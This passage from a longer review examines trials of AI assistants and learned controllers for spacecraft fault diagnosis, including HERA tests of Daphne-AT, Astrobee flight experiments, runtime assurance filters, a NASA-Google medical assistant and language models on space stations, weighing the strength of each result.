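The team then took Daphne-AT to HERA, a habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center where crews of four live in isolation for 45 days. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes the first mission, in late 2021. Each crew member worked alone on six faults, three of them with the assistant. The crew then worked together on six harder faults, again using the assistant for three. The researchers reported significant improvements in all their results so far.

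But the assistant had no significant effect on how quickly people resolved faults in HERA, where the participants included NASA engineers and pilots, according to Texas A&M Engineering. Daniel Selva, who led the research, attributes part of the difference from the earlier result to training and experience. The HERA crews spent more time with the assistant and had more opportunities to resolve different faults, so they may have had less to gain from its help.

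The number of people in the HERA trial is unclear. Texas A&M Engineering reports eight crews of four, or 32 people. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) describes four missions with 16 people. The two accounts may cover different stages of the research. With either number, the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

Josan also compared how much people trusted the assistant. The average score was 30.7 in the laboratory and 26.0 for HERA crew members working alone. Each average has a standard error of about 3, so the gap could easily be chance and is only weak evidence that more experienced people trusted the assistant less. HERA crews working as a group scored 30.6.

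Daphne-AT drew most of its knowledge from procedures that NASA had used in HERA. The trials therefore tested whether it could help people find the right procedure for a known fault, but not what a crew would do if no procedure covered the fault and the assistant offered the nearest match.

### Explanations, stated confidence and trust

In later experiments, researchers deliberately made the Daphne assistant less accurate. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, divided 30 people into three groups and gave each group an assistant with high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone used the assistant once with explanations of its recommendations and once without. Explanations improved performance, trust, confidence and awareness of the situation. The assistant's accuracy affected people's performance, workload and confidence in their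 answers, but had no significant effect on their trust.

That last result is worrying if it holds in larger samples, because people who trust a poor assistant as much as a good one have no reason to check it more often. With about ten people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in trust.

An assistant can also report how uncertain it is. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty*, compared two ways of reporting uncertainty. In one session, the assistant described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words. In the other, it gave numbers and detailed reasons. People did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the numbers and reasons helped most in those cases. Because the assistant always gave numbers and reasons together, designers cannot tell from this experiment which of them to keep.

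Medical experiments give less encouraging results. In *Fool Me Once* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 images with an AI system's help. Written explanations led them to over-rely on the system. The most useful explanations combined text with a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Explanations full of errors harmed performance even when the AI's answer was correct.

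HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. People also relied on the AI more if they saw an explanation before forming their own view. The researchers suggest asking users to commit to a first hypothesis before showing them the AI's answer. This agrees with the finding on time pressure that an aid helps when it follows a person's own assessment.

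The spacecraft and medical results may differ because a Daphne user can compare an explanation with telemetry, while someone reading a fluent description of a skin condition may have nothing to compare it with. Dutta and colleagues also tested non-astronauts on faults they had only recently learned about, and such people have more to gain from an explanation than specialists do. A crew has time to form its own view first when a cooling loop is slowly warming, but not when a rocket is breaking up.

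### Tests with delayed communication

Most of these experiments leave out mission control. Before NASA's Autonomous Mission Operations project, several simulated missions studied delayed communication during spacewalks, geology and work with robots, but they did not include failures of the spacecraft's systems. The project added equipment failures and a medical emergency to simulated missions in a prototype deep-space habitat in Houston. One-way delays ranged from about a second, as for the Moon, to five minutes, as for Mars when it is relatively close to Earth.

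Crews and flight controllers ran each situation in two ways, one of them similar to present-day space station operations. In the other, they had text messaging, better electronic procedures and software that combined diagrams of the ship's systems with automatic diagnosis. Workload generally rose with the delay, and the new tools reduced that workload. When the delay increased from 50 seconds to five minutes, the crew's workload rose with present-day methods but stayed level or fell with the new tools.

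Introducing all the tools together was a sensible way to test whether crews could cope, but it did not show how much the diagnostic software contributed. Text messages alone may have provided much of the benefit, since people can read them when ready and do not have to hold a conversation with long gaps. A lower workload also does not prove that the crew made better decisions. Parisi and colleagues still list recovery from spacecraft failures, the short delays of lunar missions and the effectiveness of countermeasures as gaps in research on communication delay.

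### From students to astronauts

Experts make the same kinds of mistake as students. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies, finds over-reliance in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams. It concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from favouring an aid's advice. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots used an aid to deal with ice on a simulated aircraft. The pilots made better decisions with correct advice than with no aid, but worse ones with wrong advice, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that the advice did not fit.

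Over-reliance therefore probably occurs in flight too, though probably not at the same rate. Astronauts have more training than the students and more to lose, and in orbit they can consult a control room. HERA also showed that a large benefit among novices can disappear among people with more practice. Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2025) note in *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution* that few experiments involve resolving faults under time and safety pressure. Trials in realistic settings often measure something else. For example, Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in Space*, asked seven simulated astronauts about their experience of using a language-model assistant.

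Faults are easier to diagnose in these experiments than in flight because they are scripted. AutoCAMS has nine malfunctions, each with its own symptoms, and the students had practised all of them. The correct diagnosis was always one of the nine, and the readings always contradicted a wrong one. The engineers who studied Starliner's thrusters had no complete list of possible faults and could not rely on the readings to rule out a wrong diagnosis.

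Faults are also far more frequent in a simulator than in flight. The students faced one about every seven minutes and saw the aid succeed 18 times before it failed. At the space station's average of 1.7 urgent anomalies a year, a crew would need more than ten years to see that many successes. Astronauts will therefore learn how far to trust a diagnostic aid mainly in simulators, and if the aid is never wrong in training, they will have no practice at catching a wrong diagnosis.

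## Trials of learned systems and AI assistants for crews

By December 2026, learned systems had steered a small robot inside the International Space Station and answered astronauts' questions in orbit. None of the trials described here put such a system in control of a crewed spacecraft. The table separates flights from ground tests, and measured results from announcements.

| System | Where and when | Public evidence |
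|---|---|---|
| Motion planner for the Astrobee robot | International Space Station, February 2025 | Measurements |
| Learned controller for Astrobee | International Space Station, May 2025 | Measurements |
| Space Llama, which searches documents | International Space Station, April 2025 | Developers' announcements |
| Wukong AI, which answers crew questions | China's Tiangong station, summer 2025 | Official announcements and a crew member's comment |
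| Safety filters for learned controllers | Simulations and laboratory drones, 2021 to 2026 | Proofs and simulations |
| Medical assistant from NASA and Google | Ground, 2025 and 2026 | Scores on three cases |
| Language models for telemetry and fault decisions | Ground, 2026 | Measurements |
| Assistant for a suspected ammonia leak | Ground, 2026 | One complete demonstration |

### A learned planner with a conventional check

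Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 centimetres wide, that flies around the station's cabin using fans. Planning its path takes a lot of computing, because the plan must respect the robot's limits and avoid obstacles. Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025), in *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, describe a neural network that speeds up this planning. The Stanford project flew on 13 February 2025. Each plan took four steps:

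1. The network received 20 numbers describing the start, the goal and a box-shaped obstacle.
2. It proposed a complete trajectory, including the forces needed to fly it. It had learned from about 13,000 solved examples from simulations.
3. A conventional optimisation program improved the proposal in repeated steps. This program enforced the laws of motion, the limits on speed and force, and a minimum distance from obstacles.
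4. Astrobee's ordinary control software flew the finished plan.

The optimisation program starts from the network's proposal or, without the network, from a straight line. A poor proposal should therefore make the program slower but not the trajectory less safe, as long as the program works correctly. Operators on the ground commanded 18 trajectories and compared the two starting points. The obstacles existed only in software. The table shows the average number of optimisation steps, with the running time in brackets.

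| Task | Straight-line start | Network's start | Change in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement without rotation | 2,096 (8.3 s) | 2,357 (8.9 s) | +12% |
| Movement with rotation | 634 (2.6 s) | 254 (1.1 s) | −60% |
| Obstacles like those in training | 4,182 (14.3 s) | 2,106 (7.0 s) | −50% |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 2,855 (11.2 s) | 3,065 (12.7 s) | +7% |

When obstacles were unfamiliar, most of the network's proposals broke a constraint, for example by passing through the obstacle, and the optimisation program had to repair them. Only eighteen trajectories were divided among four kinds of task, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

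The optimisation program could not guard against errors in Astrobee's position estimate. The robot finds its position by matching camera images to a map of the station, and parts of the Japanese module have few features to match. Its position estimate drifted there even when the plan was good. Banerjee and colleagues limited the flights to areas with more features, and operators stood ready to take over steering.

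In a flight test on 27 May 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory gave a learned system more authority by letting it send force and torque commands to Astrobee's propulsion system without an optimisation program in between. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes how the controller was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a higher score. The controller gained points for approaching the target position and orientation, and lost points for moving fast.

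The learned controller attempted eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. During the first docking attempt, Astrobee's position error exceeded a preset limit, and the software automatically switched to the standard controller, which held the robot in place. An operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded even though the ground lost the signal. The learned controller was less accurate than a simulation of the standard one, but its undocking manoeuvre stayed within the permitted error.

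Chapin and colleagues suspect that the docking failed because Astrobee misjudged its position, though they cannot confirm this from their data. If they are right, switching to the standard controller did not remove the cause, because that controller uses the same position estimate. Holding still may have worked because it requires less accuracy than docking.

### Replacing an unsafe command

Runtime assurance protects a spacecraft from unsafe commands issued by a learned controller. A monitor predicts where the next command would take the spacecraft. If a simple backup controller could still keep the spacecraft safe from there, the command goes through; otherwise, the backup takes over. Engineers then have to verify the monitor and the backup, but not the learned controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) presents this as a way to use new controllers sooner, since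 verification methods have historically trailed new control methods by years or decades.

In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) simulated a small spacecraft whose speed limit falls from about 0.6 metres a second at 100 metres from its target to 0.2 at contact. If something goes wrong, the craft can move onto a closed path around the target and stay there without using fuel. When a command is unsafe, the run time assurance filter can either switch to this backup or change the command just enough to make it safe.

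The principle is easiest to see in a straight-line approach. Let d be the distance to the docking port, v the closing speed and a the greatest deceleration the thrusters can provide. The ship can stop in time if

v² / (2a) ≤ d

The left side is the stopping distance. The monitor applies this test to the distance and speed that it predicts after the next command.

The simulated craft has a mass of 12 kilograms and a thrust of 1 newton, so it can slow by 0.083 metres per second every second. At 1 metre a second, it needs 6 metres to stop. Suppose it is 8 metres from the port, and a learned controller sends one command each second:

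- If the command is to coast, the craft will be 7 metres away and still need 6 metres to stop. The monitor allows it.
- If the command is to accelerate towards the port, the craft will be 6.96 metres away and need 7.04 metres to stop. The monitor rejects it, and the backup brakes.

If the learned controller keeps coasting, the backup will take over at 6 metres and stop the craft exactly at the port. A real docking would allow a small contact speed, but the calculation is otherwise the same.

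This guarantee depends on the range reading and the assumed thrust. If braking starts too late, the craft hits the port at a speed of

√(v² − 2ad)

If the range sensor reads 2 metres too long, the backup brakes when the reading is 6 metres but the true distance is 4, and the craft hits the port at about 0.58 metres a second. If the sensor is right but the thruster delivers only 0.75 newtons, the craft needs 8 metres to stop and has 6, so it hits at 0.5 metres a second. The monitor could detect that the craft was slowing too gradually, but the backup would already be braking as hard as it could.

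Designers can restore the guarantee by planning for the worst errors they consider possible:

v² / (2 × lowest deceleration) ≤ measured distance − largest range error

With the errors in the example, the backup would start braking at a reading of 10 metres instead of 6. A healthy craft would stop 4 metres short and have to approach again more slowly. The guarantee would still fail if the errors exceeded their assumed limits. In 2024, Starliner's thrusters lost far more thrust than its designers had planned for.

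Van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) write in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* that most research on these filters assumes the software knows the vehicle's true position and speed. Their method draws an envelope around the estimated path and requires every path inside it to be safe. They prove this protects the real vehicle if the measurement noise stays within a known limit. The proof does not cover errors in the model of the vehicle's motion. Their related work covers model errors but assumes a perfectly known position and speed, while a docking ship may have model errors and measurement noise at the same time.

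A filter can also check a human pilot's commands before they reach the thrusters. If the range sensor underestimated the distance, the filter would block safe commands, and the pilot would need a way to override it. A filter enforces only the conditions that engineers have written down, so the stopping rule would not prevent a learned controller from wasting propellant or never docking.

Flight evidence for these filters is scarce. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used drones in a laboratory to imitate spacecraft, because tests in orbit are expensive and risky.

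### The medical assistant

NASA and Google built the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant to help the astronaut responsible for medical care when no doctor is aboard or easy to reach. *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space* (Kelly, 2025), written by a Google vice president, calls the assistant a proof of concept and says early results showed promise for reliable diagnosis.

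NASA tested the assistant with a type of examination designed for medical students, in which the candidate works through a simulated patient's case while graders complete a checklist. The checklist covered the introduction, medical history, physical examination, reasoning, treatment and communication. A volunteer played the crew's medical officer.

Nelson, Al and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation*, report that an AI assistant scored 88% on an ankle injury case, 80% on ear pain and 74% on flank pain. Three doctors, one of them an astronaut, graded the cases. The scores are percentages of checklist points, not rates of correct diagnosis, so the assistant could earn most of the points on a case and still miss a critical fact.

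Correlations between the graders' scores ranged from 0.74 to more than 0.99. A high correlation shows that graders ranked the assistant's performance similarly, but not that they gave the same marks. If one grader always gave ten points fewer than another, their scores would still correlate perfectly.

According to the abstract of *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation*, the assistant did better on diagnosis than on treatment and sometimes did poorly on complex cases that depended on context. Weak treatment advice is a serious limitation because a crew that followed it could harm a patient even if the diagnosis was correct.

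The choice of model made a fairly small difference. In an earlier presentation, Nelson and colleagues reported 75% for Google's Gemma 2 and 78.5% for a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 less than a third of its size. They also stressed that much depended on the prompt, the written instructions given to the model. Changing the prompt could therefore change the assistant's medical advice even if the model stayed the same.

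The project was still a proof of concept in 2026. Le (2026), in *NASA Human Research Program’s Continue Using of AI Technology*, reports that NASA and its partners connected a handheld ultrasound scanner to the assistant's data system and demonstrated real-time diagnosis in a simulated mission. This is useful because the medical officer could check a suspected cause against an image instead of relying on symptoms alone.

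### Language models aboard two space stations

The American contractor Booz Allen sent a language model to the International Space Station in the summer of 2024. It ran on a computer already aboard, so it did not need an internet connection. According to Booz Allen's *Deploying a Large Language Model in Space*, the model was meant to find information in manuals and operating documents in response to ordinary questions.

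Booz Allen and Meta followed it with Space Llama. Via Satellite's *Booz Allen and Meta Tailor Llama AI Model for the ISS* (2025) reports that they hoped to replace paper documents and reduce the need for instructions from the ground. Reim's *Booz Allen, Meta Test 'Space Llama' AI System On Space Station* reports that the companies called the system "fully functional" after a test on 24 April 2025. That shows the software ran in orbit, but not how often its answers were right.

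Booz Allen also says that built-in safeguards guarantee that Space Llama will "never hallucinate", meaning it will never invent plausible but unsupported information. Testing could not establish this, since even 300 correct answers in a row would only support an error rate below 1 in 100. If the system showed only passages copied from its documents, it could avoid inventing text, but it could still select the wrong procedure or an outdated one.

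*Towards a Reliable Offline Personal AI Assistant for Long Duration Spaceflight* (2024) gives the example of an astronaut on a spacewalk who asks an AI assistant how to repair a part that the model's training did not cover. The model might invent steps or recommend an unsuitable tool, and its answer would sound as confident as a correct one. Further training on official procedures makes such errors less likely but does not eliminate them.

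China's Wukong AI reached the Tiangong station on a cargo ship on 15 July 2025, according to China Daily's *Space station crew gains AI assistant* (2025). Zhejiang Laboratory and the China Astronaut Research and Training Center developed it, according to China in Space's *AI Assists Taikonauts on Tiangong*. They adapted an open-source Chinese model and gave it a collection of spaceflight documents.

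Chen Dong and Wang Jie asked Wukong AI for their work schedule the day before a spacewalk in August 2025. China Daily (2025) reports that the system returned guidance and links, and that Wang called the content "highly comprehensive". The links are valuable because they let a crew check an answer against its source. But one crew member's praise does not show that the answers were accurate, and controllers on Earth could easily have corrected a mistake in the schedule.

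### Language models reading telemetry

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, could find faults in spacecraft telemetry without being trained for the task. They simulated frozen, offset and drifting readings from a spacecraft's star sensors and gyroscopes. The models did best when they predicted the next readings and software flagged large differences from the actual ones.

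The table compares the F1 scores of this method and GCAD, a specialised detector that learned from normal data. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. A faulty sensor affects how the spacecraft steers only if it is the active sensor rather than a backup.

| Detector | One signal | Several signals, faulty backup sensor | Several signals, faulty active sensor |
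|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GCAD | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The language models beat the specialised detector on single signals but did much worse when comparing several. They often mistook normal changes in other signals for faults. When Liu and colleagues asked only whether each stretch of data contained a fault, the models were right 41% to 57% of the time with several signals, about as often as a coin toss would be. They usually raised their first alarm soon after a fault began, but a coin toss would too, so this is weak evidence of skill.

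The researchers also replayed data from a real satellite whose structure was damaged in July 2022 after a gyroscope fault spread through its attitude control system. Qwen3 detected the start of the fault but had already raised two false alarms. Adding one hand-picked example of normal data to the prompt removed the false alarms. When software chose the most similar normal data instead, the model raised a false alarm that lasted more than four minutes. Extra information can therefore make a model's advice worse, though one event is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

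### Language models choosing a response

*A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) tested three models on ten problems from proposed uncrewed missions, including a probe on Saturn's moon Titan. Each model chose from a fixed list of actions. Llama 3.3 chose correctly in 80% of cases, Qwen3 in 60% and DeepSeek-V3 in 50%. With only ten problems, Llama's true accuracy could be from about 44% to 97%.

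The models made different kinds of mistakes. Llama and Qwen3 chose to correct a drifting clock immediately, although the eight-minute correction would have lost more than it gained. DeepSeek chose to continue all scientific work on Titan despite a 10% power shortage. Always choosing the most cautious action would have scored zero, so the test contained no case in which that action was right, although it often would be on a crewed ship.

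The models' stated confidence averaged 0.84 when they were right and 0.82 when they were wrong. On the clock problem, both models gave their wrong answer a confidence of 0.92. A crew that accepted only answers with a stated confidence above 0.8 would have had little protection against errors.

The paper recommends taking a majority vote among answers. But a model nearly always gave the same answer when asked the same question three times, so repeating questions would expose few mistakes. A vote among the three models would also have failed on the clock problem, because two of them made the same error. Responses took about two seconds on average, but the models ran on a commercial cloud service, so a spacecraft's computer might be much slower.

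Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage*, give a language model a narrower job. Their ground prototype replays a version of the space station's 2015 ammonia alarm:

1. Simulated telemetry raises the alarm, and fixed software ranks the possible causes.
2. The language model, speaking through a small robot, asks the crew what they saw or smelled.
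3. A wheeled robot drives to a mock heat exchanger, takes a photograph and returns a simulated ammonia reading. Nobody has to enter the suspect area.
4. The fixed software updates its ranking, and the language model explains the change.
5. After the crew approve, fixed software resets the suspected faulty unit. A separate measurement checks the air.

The language model can choose questions and inspections from a set list, but it cannot rank the causes, operate the vehicle or declare the cabin safe. The system records a failed measurement differently from one that found no ammonia. A valid negative reading applies only to the place where the robot took it, so the crew stay isolated until the final check.

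The prototype completed the whole sequence in the demonstrated run, which shows that its parts can work together, but Lopez-Francos and colleagues have not yet measured whether it improves diagnosis. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* describes a similar division of work, in which a language model calls conventional detection software and reports the result in ordinary language.

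### What makes these systems hard to verify

Conventional software also fails on inputs its designers did not foresee, as Hakuto-R's did at the crater rim, but engineers could trace that failure to a rule for rejecting altitude readings. A neural network has no such written rule, so engineers have to find its limits by testing. Banerjee and colleagues suggest detecting unfamiliar inputs and returning to the straight-line start. That would help only if the detector recognised those inputs, and the detector would need its own tests.

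The desired behaviour is also harder to specify. A requirement can state that a valve must close within two seconds, but no short list of conditions defines good medical advice. Developers instead use substitutes, such as a checklist for the medical assistant or a score for the Astrobee controller, and a system can do well on these while failing at something they leave out.

Test results apply only to the combination of model, prompt and documents that was tested. If a developer replaces the model during a long mission, the new one may correct old errors and introduce others. The crew would need new tests before relying on it as much as they relied on the old one.

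### Could an assistant replace experts on the ground?

Near Mars, a crew could wait 40 minutes or more for an answer from Earth, while an onboard assistant could search manuals and old fault reports in seconds. A crew without a doctor might benefit even from imperfect medical advice. It is therefore fairer to compare a small crew with an assistant to the same crew without one than to compare the assistant to a full control room.

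Language models have run on station computers, and the medical assistant earned most of the available points on three common complaints. In the laboratory, Daphne-AT helped people without astronaut training resolve known faults. Assistants therefore look promising for finding documents and suggesting possible causes, but these results do not show that a trained crew would make better decisions with a language model.

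Critics can reply that experts matter most when no procedure fits the fault. The trials partly support this argument, since Astrobee's planner lost its advantage around unfamiliar obstacles and the medical assistant had trouble with complex cases. The experiments with diagnostic aids also showed that a confident wrong answer can leave people worse off than no answer. Specialists in a control room can challenge one another using different data and experience, whereas copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes.

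However, the low scores apply only to the models tested, several of which were small or released well before the tests. They do not measure what newer models could do, especially with access to specialised detectors. A better model might diagnose far more faults correctly, but its developers would still have to show how often it was wrong and how well its confidence matched its accuracy.

For now, learned systems are safest where something else can check their output. A conventional program can check that a planned path avoids a wall, because engineers can define a safe distance. It cannot check a diagnosis this way when the true cause is unknown, so the crew need new evidence, such as an air sample or an ultrasound image, and enough time to collect it.

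Lopez-Francos and colleagues propose testing their system in NASA's simulated Mars habitat, where researchers could measure diagnostic accuracy, workload, trust and the quality of decisions made with limited help from Earth. To test whether an assistant can replace missing expertise, such a trial would need faults that neither the crew nor the assistant had seen before, and a comparison group working without the assistant.
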